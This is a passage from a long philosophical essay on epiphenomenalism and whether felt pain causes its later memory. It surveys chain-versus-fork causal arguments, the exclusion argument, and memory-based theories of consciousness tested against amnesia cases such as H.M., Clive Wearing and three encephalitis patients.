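We can't tell from ordinary data which diagram is right. If 60 of 100 patients have the brain activity that goes with severe pain, both diagrams predict that those 60 will hurt and remember it, and that the other 40 will do neither (assuming that every arrow is reliable). The predictions differ only if pain and this brain activity can occur separately. If ten of the 60 had the activity but no pain, they would have no record of pain if the chain is right, but would remember pain just like the other 50 if the fork is right. The chain implies that Pr(*R* | *P*, *Q*) = Pr(*R* | *Q*),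 and the fork implies that Pr(*R* | *P*, *Q*) = Pr(*R* | *P*). If *P* and *Q* always occur together, these probabilities are the same. And if the fork were right, we couldn't identify those ten by asking, because they too would groan and say that it hurt.

The main reason for preferring the fork is causal closure, the principle that any physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Muscles move the patient's lips, nerves drive the muscles, and other nerves drive those. If pain is non-physical, there seems to be no gap in this sequence for it to fill. *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (Strøm-Hansen, 2021) points out that closure doesn't quite rule out a second, mental cause of the same movement. But such a cause would be superfluous, and we could never have evidence of it.

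### The argument from memory

Few philosophers defend epiphenomenalism, and memory is one reason. If experiences cause nothing in the brain, the causal theory of memory seems to imply that nobody remembers any experience. People's reports of their experiences raise the same difficulty.

Philosophers call the general form of this the self-stultification objection. A report of an experience expresses knowledge only if the experience helped to cause the report. According to epiphenomenalism, experiences never help to cause reports, so no such report expresses knowledge. That includes the reports epiphenomenalists rely on when they claim that brain events cause experiences.

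In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers replies that the causal theory may be right about most memories but wrong about memories of experience. He gives the example of remembering the tangy smell of mothballs in a closet from childhood. His cognitive state at the time is causally connected to his cognitive state now, and he thinks this is enough. As a child he formed a belief about the smell, and that belief led to his later ones. Simply experiencing the smell, a direct relation he calls acquaintance, justified the original belief. If someone insists that remembering requires a causal link to the smell itself, Chalmers is willing to say that we only "pseudo-remember" our experiences, and he thinks nothing important would be lost.

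That may be right if all we want is for people to have true beliefs about their past experiences. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to say that the pain caused the memory, because Chalmers has conceded for the sake of argument that it didn't. In an online reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of epiphenomenalism, Chalmers said that he does not endorse the view himself, though he accepts the logical possibility of zombies, beings physically identical to people but without experiences.

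Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, develops Chalmers's account of memory into four conditions. Applied to the patient, they are:

- She felt pain during the pull.
- Her brain recorded information about the brain activity that went with the pain.
- Her brain later uses this information to generate a new experience that resembles the pain.
- The new experience is part of her present state of remembering.

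These conditions distinguish real memories from apparent ones. Someone who seems to remember being Napoleon may have a vivid experience now, but it doesn't come from a record of Napoleon's brain activity. Anthony Rudd objects that an account like this preserves only the appearance of memory. Yetter-Chappell replies that epiphenomenalists only need an account that works on their own terms.

It seems consistent. However, the first condition does not help produce the memory. If the brain activity had occurred without the pain, the same record would have formed and the patient would now have the same experience of remembering. She would be wrong about her past, and nothing available to her now could reveal the mistake.

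In a related argument, the philosopher Robert Kirk imagines that brain processes also produce tiny electrical currents that mirror them exactly and affect nothing. We would know nothing of these currents, so he asks why we should know about experiences if they also have no effects. Yetter-Chappell answers that experiences are parts of the person who has them, whereas the currents are not. This is a reasonable reply about a pain that someone is having now. But a past pain is no longer part of the person's mind, and the person can know about it only through the physical record.

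### Robinson's reply

William Robinson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, defends the fork by examining the chain. Suppose that the pain causes one brain event, which causes a second, and the second makes the patient say that it hurt. Interactionists will still want to say that the second event conveys knowledge of the pain, even though the pain didn't directly cause it. Robinson asks why it does, since nothing in the event itself shows whether pain was among its causes. But the event would not be occurring unless the pain had recently occurred. That is also true in the fork, so if it is enough for knowledge in the chain, it should be enough in the fork.

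Robinson also argues that the demand for a causal link between a belief and its object comes from thinking about perception. In Strøm-Hansen's example, I know that there is a penguin in the bathtub only if the penguin helped to cause my belief. It doesn't follow that I know my own pain in the same way. Robinson adds that the demand leads to a regress, since knowing one mental event would require a second, and knowing the second would require a third. Strøm-Hansen defends him on the main point but rejects the regress argument, because the second event doesn't have to be known.

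Dwayne Moore has replied that a report of pain counts as knowledge only if the pain itself caused it. Roger made up a story that happened to match the magic show he had seen, and his case shows that accuracy isn't enough for remembering. But Roger was right by luck, whereas in the fork a law of nature ensures that the pain and the record go together. So his case doesn't show that Moore is right to require more than a reliable common cause.

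Michael Pauen questions whether that common cause is reliable. Epiphenomenalists believe that laws independent of the laws of physics connect brain events with experiences, so they must admit that there could be a world with our physics but without those laws. To show that we don't live in such a world, we would need evidence from memory that certain experiences have regularly accompanied certain brain events. But our memories would be the same in both worlds. Alexander Staudacher answers that this is like asking someone to prove that they are not a brain in a vat, which nobody expects physicists to do before they do physics.

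The comparison is partly fair, because every theory faces sceptical doubts that it cannot answer. Robinson constructs one for physicalism, in which pain is a combination of a brain property and a phase of the moon. But people who believe in tables think that tables cause their beliefs about them and worry only that this might be false, whereas epiphenomenalists already hold that past pains did not cause their memories of pain.

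Swinburne (2016), in *Could anyone justifiably believe epiphenomenalism?*, uses this to argue that nobody could be justified in believing epiphenomenalism. He argues that a theory needs evidence, which ultimately comes from apparent experience, memory and testimony, and that we should stop trusting an apparent memory if we learn that no past belief caused it. Epiphenomenalists can reply that past beliefs do cause memories, provided that beliefs are brain states. Chalmers can give this reply because for these purposes he treats beliefs as functional states that a zombie could share, but Yetter-Chappell, who holds that beliefs are essentially conscious, cannot.

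### Shadows that nobody could talk about

Yudkowsky's essay *Causal Reference* (2012) raises a different worry, that if experiences affected nothing, we couldn't talk about them. He imagines a computer program that simulates balls bouncing off one another, along with shadows that follow the balls but never affect them. A programmer could see the shadows on a screen, but an inhabitant made of balls could not, because observing something means being affected by it.

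Yudkowsky then supposes that whoever runs our universe has added two hidden variables. Each time he sneezes, one switches to its second value and the other to its first. One day he wonders whether some variable is set to 1 whenever he sneezes. Neither variable has ever affected him, so there seems to be no answer to which one he is thinking about. He concludes that if experiences were like these variables, the physical brain of a philosopher who wrote about them would be producing nonsense.

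Chalmers had already argued that we can refer to things that have never affected us. The phrase "the largest star in the universe" picks out a star even if no light from it has ever reached us. But we understand the phrase because we have encountered other stars and other large things. We have no such description of the hidden variables. Chalmers thinks acquaintance lets us refer to experience without one, so his view depends on whether acquaintance can do this without causing anything.

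Yudkowsky also says that the match between what people say and their idle experiences would violate the Markov condition for causal models. Roughly, this condition says that once we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, it carries no further information about anything it doesn't cause. This seems mistaken as an objection to the fork, because once we hold *P* fixed, *Q* carries no further information about *R*, as the condition requires. His complaint has more force against the idea that a brain could arrive at a detailed and correct *theory* of experiences that never affected it. A common cause explains why the patient says "it hurts" when she is in pain, but it is less clear what would explain a philosopher's success in working out that pain is non-physical.

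In the comments beneath the essay, one reader defended the fork, suggesting that the brain's past state both produced the experience and recorded information about itself, and that recall recreates a similar state, which produces a similar experience. Another reader asked what had caused the brain state that made the defender's hands type those words. After thinking it over, the defender gave up epiphenomenalism as "incoherent and confused". The abandoned account is close to the one that Yetter-Chappell published ten years later, so it can't have been obviously incoherent. But it did conflict with the defender's existing functionalism, which defines pain by its effects, while epiphenomenalism holds that pain has none.

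### Why an intervention doesn't settle it

The usual way to tell a chain from a fork is to intervene. In Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober's example, long-tailed mice have long-tailed offspring, but cutting the parents' tails doesn't shorten the offspring's. The parents' genes cause both generations' long tails, and cutting the tails doesn't change the genes.

The equivalent for pain would be to remove the patient's pain and leave her brain activity unchanged. No drug does this. An anaesthetic changes the brain, so it changes *P* along with *Q*, and so does silencing engram cells. No experimenter can separate pain from brain activity if a law of nature ties them together, and the experiment doesn't make sense if they are the same thing. Evidence that the brain starts preparing some decisions before people are conscious of deciding doesn't help either, because it concerns the timing of particular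 conscious states.

Shapiro and Sober conclude that it is unfair to say an experience has no effects on the grounds that it adds nothing to the effects of its physical basis. Testing this would require changing the experience while keeping the basis fixed, which is impossible, so no experience could pass the test. Michael Baumgartner replies that their conclusion conflicts with the theory of causation they rely on, which defines a cause as something we could change, with the other causes held fixed, so as to change the effect. If we can't change pain while holding the brain fixed, then by that definition it makes no sense to call the pain a cause.

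James Woodward, who developed this theory of causation, would relax the rule so that when one thing depends on another by its nature, we don't have to hold the second fixed when testing whether the first is a cause. A shopper's total bill can't change while the price and quantity of every item stay the same, yet it seems right to say that the total made her put something back. If pain depends on brain activity as the total depends on prices and quantities, we can change both together and count the pain as a cause if the memory changes.

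But a barometer reading doesn't depend on air pressure in this way, so the test should still apply to it. Dualists think pain is more like the barometer reading, because a law connects it to the brain and that law could have been different. So before we can say what an intervention shows about pain, we have to decide whether pain is distinct from the brain activity, which was the original dispute.

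### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that the dispute has only one comfortable way out. Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia* (2021), lays out the argument as five claims that can't all be true. For the patient, they come to this:

1. The pain caused the record.
2. The record had a sufficient physical cause at the time, namely the brain activity.
3. An event doesn't have two sufficient causes at once unless it is overdetermined, as when a person gets wet by swimming in the rain.
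4. Memories of pain are not routinely overdetermined.
5. The pain is not the brain activity.

Epiphenomenalists give up claim 1, interactionists give up claim 2, and Kim would have us give up claim 5, at least for mental states in general. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) calls this last option a "forced identity", on the grounds that the mental state would otherwise accompany the physical cause without having any effect. But Baysan suggests that dualists have little reason to accept claim 2, and that physicalists who don't identify mental properties with physical ones can reject claim 3.

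Baysan also points to a position between the chain and the fork. If someone throws a red brick at a window, the throw breaks the window, but the brick's redness plays no part. Perhaps the patient's pain experience caused her memory in the same way, without its painfulness playing any part. We could then still say that the experience caused the memory, but we would have to give up the more natural thought that she remembers the pull because it hurt.

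The exclusion argument is also a problem for premise 1, that an experience is a state the brain *computes*. The same computed state could presumably occur in different neurons, in another patient or in the same patient next year. If so, it is not identical to any particular pattern of firing, and Kim can ask what it causes that the firing doesn't already cause. Sydney Shoemaker answers that the state's causal powers are a subset of the powers of whatever neurons realise it, and that these may be the powers that matter for the effect. The patient would have the same memory if slightly different neurons had carried the same pain, but a different memory if the pain had been milder, whichever neurons carried it. So the memory seems to depend more on the computed state than on the exact neurons.

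Kim objected that Shoemaker assumes the state has causal powers, which is what he needed to show. Some philosophers also distinguish causes that make a difference to an effect from causes that actively produce it. An epiphenomenalist can accept that pain is the first kind of cause while holding that only neurons are the second. That would be enough for premise 4, which requires only dependence.

### Attempts since 2025

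Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, try to remove the conflict with physics by arguing that physical laws describe how states change without distinguishing causes from effects. For example, force equals mass times acceleration whichever way round we write the equation, but we can usually change an object's acceleration by pushing it and can't usually change the push by altering the acceleration. In their view, we add the causal direction. If they are right, physical laws imply that physical states determine later physical states, but not that all causes are physical.

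They then describe a mechanism that is supposed to let a whole system act on its parts. The lower level consists of neurons and synapses. At the higher level, the system treats networks of neurons as functions and selects some of them, in a certain order, to form an equation. Feedback adjusts the neurons until the equation holds. Because the selection follows its own rules, changing it changes what the neurons do. They propose that consciousness has its effects by changing the selection, much as a shift of attention might.

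This gives a definite form to the often vague claim that experiences have effects. If the patient's pain changed what she attended to, it could change what her brain stored. However, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that their model becomes an ordinary one-level physical system if we ignore causal direction, and they are agnostic about felt qualities considered in isolation. A dualist could accept the whole mechanism and still say that the feeling is a by-product of it.

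*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) gives a stricter definition of the epiphenomenalism that such models have to avoid. A higher-level state is epiphenomenal if we can compute it from the lower-level state, as *X* = *b*(*x*), and the next lower-level state depends only on lower-level variables. By this definition, even if "she is in pain" predicted the patient's behaviour better than any measurements of her neurons we could actually make, that would not be evidence that the pain has any effect. The switch model's equations include *E* among the causes from the start, so they assume that *E* has effects and can't be used to show it.

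Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, defends interactionism and gives up causal closure. People write about the blueness of the ocean, so their writing contains information about how blue looks, and Brownstein thinks this information must have come from the experience. Quantum mechanics usually gives only probabilities for what we will observe, and he proposes that experiences influence which outcome occurs. If so, the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate those probabilities, can't be exactly right.

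Unlike epiphenomenalism, this proposal should in principle make a measurable difference. Experiments have so far agreed with the Born rule, although hardly any have tested it in a living brain. Brownstein's observation about writing is weak support for the proposal because it fits epiphenomenalism equally well. An epiphenomenalist can say that the information on the page came from the brain activity that also produced the experience of blue.

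### What identity buys

If the pain *Q* is the brain state *P*, then *Q* helped to cause the record *R*, because *P* did. The chain and the fork become the same diagram, with a single arrow from the experience to the record. Evidence about how brain activity leads to memory, including the engram experiments, is then also evidence about how experiences lead to memory.

But dualists argue that *Q* is not *P*. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red, which suggests that the physical facts leave something out. Many people also find that no amount of information about neurons explains why their firing should hurt. The five-step argument for stored experiences doesn't answer either point. It assumes that experiences are computed states,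 so using it to refute epiphenomenalism would be circular.

One can still argue for the identity from the nearly universal belief that we remember pain because we felt it. If physical causes are enough to explain the memory, and routine overdetermination is implausible, the simplest way to keep that belief is to suppose that the pain was one of the physical causes. Jackson himself later became a physicalist. *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?* reports an argument by Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell that physical facts must fully account for an epiphenomenalist's reasons for believing in anything non-physical. If so, she would have had those reasons whether or not the non-physical thing existed. *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism* (2019) argues instead that direct acquaintance with experience can dispel the main objections to epiphenomenalism. The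 argument from memory doesn't refute epiphenomenalism, but it leaves epiphenomenalists needing special accounts of memory, knowledge and reference.

The part of the argument about unread states depends much less on whether the experience is identical to its physical basis. Even if epiphenomenalism is true, whether the state that carried the pain had later effects still depends on whether the brain stored or used it.

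Premise 1 also doesn't specify which computed state the pain is. The pain can help cause the record if it exists before the record, but not if it is the record, because nothing causes itself.

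## Theories on which being recorded makes a state conscious

Some theorists think that the pain is the record, or that it begins only when something in the brain reads the record. The argument in steps assumes that the sedated patient's brain first computes her pain and then either stores it or doesn't. On these theorists' view, her brain first registers the pull without any feeling and then records it, and she hurts only as a result of the recording. If they are right, a brain event that left no record would not be an experience, so it could not be an example of an experience without effects.

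The implications for her depend on how long a record has to last. Some theorists mean a memory that a person could recall years later, and others mean a trace that lasts about half a second.

### Recording and replay

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, calls his version the Cartesian Camcorder. As Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher* (2016) summarizes it, sensations and thoughts are unconscious when they occur. An internal memory system records some of them, and other parts of the mind can replay a recording and "watch" it, immediately or later. To be conscious of a sensation or thought is to watch its recording. The watching is also a mental event, so the system can record that too.

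The recordings are summaries that use concepts the person already has. The patient's recording would contain something like "he's pulling my arm and it hurts", not the raw signals from the joint. Drescher suggests that the recordings also leave out how the brain computed the sensation. He compares sensations to gensyms, symbols in the programming language Lisp. A program can check whether two gensyms are the same but can't find out anything else about them. If the Camcorder receives only the fact that pain differs from itching, and perhaps how strong each is, the patient can tell them apart but can't explain what the difference is like.

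The model also explains why nobody notices the unconscious stage. A person can check whether a sensation is conscious only by replaying it, and replaying it makes it conscious, just as opening a fridge to check the light turns the light on.

For Drescher, then, a state must be both recorded and replayed to become conscious. Suppose the patient's brain recorded the pull at noon but nothing replayed the recording until six in the evening. She would first become conscious of the pull at six, although she would seem to remember that it hurt at noon. Drescher describes his intuitions on the subject as pre-theoretical, so he might not want to defend this implication.

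Joscha Bach places a similar recorder mainly in the prefrontal cortex. According to Closer To Truth, he compares the areas of the cortex to the instruments of an orchestra, all playing at once, and the recorder to their conductor. The conductor directs attention among the areas, resolves conflicts, and writes parts of what it attended to into a "protocol". Each point in the protocol contains links that can reactivate the corresponding pattern of cortical activity, so the brain can rebuild the episode. The conductor can also attend to the protocol and record that it did so, which is how a person can remember having had an experience. Anything left out of the protocol cannot affect what people say or how they think of themselves. Bach thinks that without a conductor we would be like sleepwalkers, able to perceive and move but not to reflect.

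Bach goes further than Drescher. He claims that being able to access a memory of having had an experience is both necessary and sufficient for phenomenal consciousness, and that "the actuality of experience itself is irrelevant." Sufficiency is harder to accept than necessity. The patient with the implanted record of severe pain could access such a memory as soon as she woke, so Bach's claim, taken literally, implies that her consciousness was no different from that of a patient who was awake for the pull. Bach could reply that both women have the same experience when they remember, and that ordinary pain is itself only a very recent memory. But most people would still think that the patient with the implanted record was spared pain that the other patient felt.

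### Perceiving half a second late

*Consciousness as a Memory System* (Budson, Richman and Kensinger, 2022) starts from experiments on timing. If a red disk appears for 40 milliseconds and a green disk then replaces it for another 40, people see a single yellow disk. If an experimenter quickly taps someone five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder, the taps seem to hop up the arm. In both cases a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex as much as 370 milliseconds after a picture can also change what people see. When Benjamin Libet stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch, people felt a tingle only if the stimulation lasted about 500 milliseconds.

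Budson and his co-authors conclude that people never perceive the world directly and only remember it. For the patient, the steps would be:

1. Her brain registers the pull unconsciously, and may already have started the groan.
2. A sensory memory holds the result very briefly.
3. Attention brings some of it into working memory, where it combines with what she already knows and expects.
4. About half a second after the pull, she consciously remembers it. Her brain dates the pain to the time of the pull, so she notices no delay.

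They think the brain also makes decisions unconsciously, and that people are conscious only of remembering them. On their account, consciousness first evolved as part of episodic memory, because recombining past events helps an animal plan, and only later came to support reasoning and language. They deny that this view makes consciousness epiphenomenal, because conscious memories inform later decisions. They think subjective experience can no more be separated from the use of this memory system than heat can from the motion of molecules.

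The timing experiments are better evidence that conscious perception is delayed than that it is a kind of memory. If seeing a disk takes several hundred milliseconds, a second disk shown in that time can affect what a person sees, whether or not seeing is a kind of remembering. A camera with a long exposure also blends a red light with a green one that follows it, but we wouldn't say the camera remembered the red light. Dennett used the same kind of illusion to argue instead that there may be no fact about whether the brain revised an experience or only the memory of it.

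Budson has since combined his theory with the work of the psychologist Donna Rose Addis and of Hinze Hogendoorn, who studies the timing of perception. Boston University, where Budson teaches, reports Hogendoorn's view that at timescales of milliseconds to seconds "there is no hard natural boundary between perception and memory." Addis had argued that remembering, imagining and perceiving events all use one simulation process, in which the brain combines existing knowledge and reinstated perceptions with incoming information. In their joint 2026 theory, unconscious perception maintains an editable timeline, a best estimate of the past, present and future, and being conscious means remembering what is on that timeline.

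The account of the joint theory that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted adds that three large networks, including the default mode network, are critical for consciousness because they are critical for simulation and memory. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, in which Budson and colleagues proposed that each region of the cortex can be conscious by itself, since they knew of no single region whose loss makes a person unconscious. If the visual cortex can support visual experience by itself, it isn't clear why that experience should need the default mode network.

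### A memory that produces the experience

Matt Faw, a filmmaker who developed his theory with Bill Faw, gives the hippocampus the central role in conscious experience. On his account, many regions of the brain process sights, sounds, bodily states and thoughts in parallel and send the results to the hippocampus, which binds them into one simplified episode. The hippocampus then sends this new episodic memory back to other parts of the brain, where it helps to correct errors and predict what comes next. Unified experience arises only when the memory activates the regions that receive it. Faw compares the hippocampus to a news organisation that edits many reports into one story and broadcasts it, but he stresses that no part of the brain watches the broadcast.

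On this view, a new episodic memory of the pull causes the patient's pain, whereas in step 5 of the argument the pain causes the memory.

*Global Workspace Dynamics* proposes, more cautiously, that the hippocampus helps to specify conscious experiences as well as encoding memories of them, partly because it would be odd if such closely related functions were unconnected. The paper belongs to the global workspace tradition, in which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Recordings from the region around the hippocampus follow what subjects consciously perceive, but we would expect the same if the region only recorded experiences that formed elsewhere. The proposal also allows that many other regions can contribute contents, so losing the hippocampus need not end experience.

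### Remembering how sensations compare

Hakwan Lau, working with LeDoux and others, proposes a different role for memory. In the visual cortex, similar colours activate overlapping groups of neurons, so scarlet shares more neurons with crimson than with blue. Lau thinks that networks in the prefrontal and parietal cortex learn these patterns of overlap over time, forming an implicit memory of how easily a person can tell any sensation from any other. We can picture this memory as a space in which sensations that are harder to tell apart are closer together. On his view, what it is like to see scarlet depends on where scarlet falls in that space.

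The same networks also monitor whether sensory activity reflects the world at that moment or comes from imagination or random noise. Whether a person has an ordinary conscious perception depends on how the monitor classifies the activity. Lau uses this to explain blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they can't see. The signal is good enough to guide the hand, but the monitor doesn't classify it as a perception of the world. Ordinary memories then add meaning, as when the patient recognises that it is her shoulder again.

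Lau calls this a mnemonic view, but the memory it requires is of how sensations compare, which the patient acquired over many years. Her brain need not record anything about this particular pull, so the pull could hurt without leaving any trace. The view does exclude a conscious pain that nothing reads, because the monitor must take the pain signal as input.

Lau's work also suggests an objection to the idea that holding something in working memory makes it conscious. People can keep a friend's face in mind without seeming to see it, so working memory isn't enough for the experience of *seeing*. But the remembered face could still be conscious, and Budson and his co-authors would say that it is conscious as a memory.

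### What happens to the argument

| Theory | What the brain records | What reads the record | When consciousness begins | Could a pull that left no record hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian Camcorder | Summaries of sensations and thoughts | Other parts of the mind | On replay | No |
| Cortical conductor | Whatever the conductor attended to | The conductor | When it can access the protocol | No |
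| Conscious memory system | Unconscious perceptions, decisions and actions | Working memory | About half a second later | No |
| Hippocampal simulation | One episode, bound together from many reports | Regions that receive the new memory | When the memory activates them | No |
| Higher-order mnemonic view | How sensations compare with one another | A monitor in the prefrontal and parietal cortex | When the monitor classes a signal as perception | Yes |

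If any of the first four theories is right, the bottom row of the table of switches contains no experiences. Step 8 would still be true, but nobody would feel anything in the cases it describes.

Whether step 5 survives depends on what happens after the first record. Call that record *R*₁, the conscious experience *E*, and the memory that the patient has the next day *R*₂. If her brain records the act of reading *R*₁, we get

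*R*₁ → *E* → *R*₂

and the experience helps to cause the later memory, as step 5 requires. But *R*₁ might itself last and develop into the next day's memory, in which case we get

*E* ← *R*₁ → *R*₂

and the experience plays no part. Drescher and Bach both allow for recordings of recordings, so either pattern could occur in their models, perhaps both at once. This looks like the dispute about epiphenomenalism, but here an experiment could in principle decide. *R*₁ and the reading of it are different physical events, so someone could block the reading, leave *R*₁ alone, and see whether the patient still remembers the pull the next day.

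A weaker theory requires only that the brain *could* have recorded the state. The stronger theories contain hints of this. Bach writes that a system must be *able* to access the memory, and Budson and his co-authors say that attention selects the contents that could be stored as episodic memories. On the weaker theory, a pain the brain never recorded could still have been conscious.

When a theory requires only that a conscious state could be recorded in memory, it isn't obvious what "could" means for a patient whose sedative is blocking new memories. If the pain state only has to be ready for storage, so that nothing about the state itself would need to change, the patient can be in pain while the drug blocks storage. If the route into memory also has to be open, a drug that closed it completely would remove the pain as well.

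The stricter reading has a strange result when two patients' brains are in exactly the same state except that a drug has disabled some cells in one patient's hippocampus. The patient with working cells would already be in pain and the other would not, even though no signal from the pull has yet reached those cells in either brain. Theories that require an actual record avoid this result, because on those theories the experience starts only once the record exists. The looser reading also avoids it and is close to Block's definition of access consciousness, so it seems the better form of the weaker theory. But it leaves only a weak link between consciousness and memory, since a state can be ready for storage in a brain that will never store anything again.

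### Awake without new memories

If every experience had to be a new episodic memory, people who can't form episodic memories would have no experiences. Madan (2023), in *Memory and Consciousness*, replies to Budson and his co-authors that consciousness is possible without episodic memory, citing H.M. and Clive Wearing. Wearing, a British musician, developed one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record after a herpes infection of the brain. Both men could still hold a conversation and describe what was in front of them.

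Budson and his co-authors accept that damage to the hippocampus does not seem to disrupt consciousness "in the ordinary sense of the term". Their theory can allow for this because it counts sensory and working memory as parts of the conscious memory system, and patients with amnesia still have both. Drescher could give a similar answer, since a Camcorder needs to keep a recording only until something replays it. Bach could too, since his protocol depends mainly on the prefrontal cortex and not on the hippocampus.

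Budson and his co-authors think that patients with amnesia lose some aspects of consciousness. People with hippocampal damage have difficulty seeing subtle differences between scenes, and damage to the neighbouring cortex causes similar difficulty with faces. People with hippocampal damage also struggle to imagine the future and to update their sense of who they are. The perceptual problems are relevant, but the others seem less so, because a person who can't imagine next summer can still be fully conscious of a toothache. Budson and his co-authors also speculate that consciousness would not be normal in someone who had no working hippocampus from birth. The closest evidence gives this little support, because people with damage to parts of the hippocampus from around the time of birth show no obvious impairment of consciousness, though their damage was not complete.

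Faw can't appeal to short-term stores, because in his theory unified experience comes from the hippocampus. He replies to Thomson's objection about H.M. by distinguishing two senses of "conscious". H.M. was awake, attentive and responsive, so he was conscious in the sense that other people could observe. Faw thinks that separate regions of H.M.'s brain were also aware of their own material, but that H.M. lacked the experience of being one self in one world, which nobody can observe from outside.

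This reply is hard to refute, but it weakens the support for the theory. In 1968, Brenda Milner and her colleagues reported that H.M. often described his state, unprompted, as "like waking from a dream". If his descriptions of his own condition are not evidence of a unified experience, it is unclear why anyone else's should be. Yet Faw relies on how experience seems to people with intact brains when he describes what the theory has to explain.

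Unlike Budson and his co-authors, Madan thinks the brain can use episodic memory without consciousness. Some animals remember what happened, where and when, and Madan thinks this should count as episodic memory whether or not they consciously relive the event. He also suggests that unconscious episodic memory might explain how a single experience can affect a person's later choices. If he is right, a process can read a record of an event without making the event conscious.

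Two experiments that Budson and his co-authors discuss raise the same problem. In one, researchers masked stimuli so heavily that people should not have seen them consciously. The stimuli made some participants faster at later judgements, but no more accurate. In the other, people said where something had appeared a short time earlier. They did better than chance even when they reported not seeing it, and their brain activity on those trials differed from that on trials when they reported seeing it.

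In response, Budson and his co-authors suggest that people may have been partly conscious of the masked stimuli, or that the stimuli may have engaged the episodic system too weakly to form a true episodic memory. They would prefer not to use the term "working memory" for the store that held the unseen locations. They also remark that unconscious explicit memory would be a contradiction in terms. These replies protect the theory, but if a record counts as the right kind of memory only when it is conscious, the record can't explain what makes a state conscious.

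### Patients who kept waking up

Clive Wearing wrote "I am now awake" in his diary again and again, as if he had just come round from a long period of unconsciousness. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people at a hospital in Toulouse who had the same kind of feeling. Two were men, diagnosed at 50 and 45, and one was a woman, diagnosed at 54. All three had autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain, and the disease had inflamed the hippocampus on both sides.

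Their amnesia was severe. Each scored more than four standard deviations below average at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. The younger man forgot things within seconds or minutes. Out of five questions about the date, he got none right, the woman one and the older man three. But they could all hold a conversation and describe how they felt. The older man said he realised he was in the room but wasn't aware of having been there before, and that "all my perceptions feel immediate and novel." The younger man felt as if he had just woken from "a three-minute nap". The woman said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today." None of them had just been asleep. Both men found the feeling strange, but the woman did not seem to question it.

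Servais and colleagues think the patients were conscious from moment to moment but had lost the sense of one moment continuing from the last. They name the condition after William James's description of consciousness as an unbroken stream. The memory theory of Budson and colleagues may explain the condition. If memory normally connects each conscious moment to the one before, a patient whose brain doesn't retain a memory of the previous moment may feel that they have only just become conscious.

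A simpler explanation is that someone who finds no memory of the past few minutes may conclude that they were unconscious, since that is the usual reason for such a gap. Each moment of their experience might then be much like anyone else's, and only their belief about the past would be wrong. That belief does appear to have been wrong, because the patients were awake and responsive. But this doesn't easily explain why many people with severe amnesia have similar gaps and don't report waking up. Patients with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows thiamine deficiency, don't typically report it.

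Servais and colleagues therefore doubt that memory loss is enough to produce the feeling. They suggest that the damage may have to be sudden, since slow damage gives the brain time to adapt, and that it may have to affect both sides of the brain, possibly in a network that extends beyond the hippocampus. They also allow that other doctors may have missed the feeling. The evidence is three sets of clinical interviews, with no systematic tests of how the patients judged durations and no standard questions that would reveal the feeling in others. The cases also differ in other ways. The woman had temporal lobe epilepsy and a previous stroke, and the younger man had received radiotherapy to his whole brain. Servais and colleagues describe the cases as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

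*Consciousness and memory* (1992), a commentary, describes a lack of precise information separating Korsakoff patients' immediate awareness from their later episodic memory of a conscious experience. The interviews supply such information, since the Toulouse patients described their immediate awareness while they had it, and their later memory was very poor. This is strong evidence against any theory on which an experience has to leave a memory that lasts for minutes, but no evidence against a theory that requires a memory of only half a second.

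### When half a second counts as memory

Hogendoorn had earlier defended the broad use of "memory" in *Blurred Lines* (2023), a commentary on Budson and his co-authors. Signals take time to travel through the nervous system, so conscious experience must lag behind the world, and in a sense we always perceive the past. Conscious perception is therefore memory if a memory is any present state that represents something past.

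A delay can't be what makes perception conscious, because unconscious perception is delayed too. The signals that guide a blindsight patient's hand toward an object take time to arrive, and they represent where the object was a moment ago. Even a thermometer lags behind the temperature of a room.

Besides a delay, Budson and his co-authors require that a content move from sensory memory into working memory. This is a substantial claim about consciousness, but it isn't about *episodic* memory. Working memory doesn't let a person recall a past event after attention has moved elsewhere, and H.M. could still use it. Budson and his co-authors describe their theory as mostly consistent with global workspace theory, and say the major difference is their claim about what consciousness was originally for. That claim might be true even if individual experiences no longer depend on episodic memory,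 just as feathers may have evolved to keep animals warm before any of them flew.

Theorists still disagree about unread states. Block would say that people may have experienced all twelve of Sperling's letters, while Budson and his co-authors say that people became conscious only of the letters the tone drew their attention to. Budson and his co-authors think it makes little sense to speak of an experience that the conscious mind can't access. On their view, some process always uses an experience, at least briefly. In the three-switch model, the switch for immediate use must therefore be on for an experience to occur, but the switch for the episodic record can be off.

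If the sedated patient's pain guided her answer to the nurse, she easily meets that condition, since she had to keep the pain in mind long enough to speak. On Budson's theory, her failure to recall it ten minutes later is no reason to think she felt nothing. On Faw's theory, she had no unified experience of the pull if the drug stopped her hippocampus from binding the episode together. But she did have that experience if her hippocampus formed the episode and sent it around the brain, and the drug only prevented it from lasting.

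## What an experience does before it is forgotten

The sedated patient could answer the nurse's question without forming a memory that lasted until the afternoon, because she had to hold the question and her pain in working memory only until she finished answering.

### Using a pain for a few seconds

Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Consciousness from the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View*, divide working memory into two parts. The larger part is all currently active information, including old memories that something has just called up and new information that the brain has not finished consolidating. The smaller part, the focus of attention, is within the larger one and holds only three to five items at a time. Cowan and colleagues think a person is conscious of whatever is in the focus.

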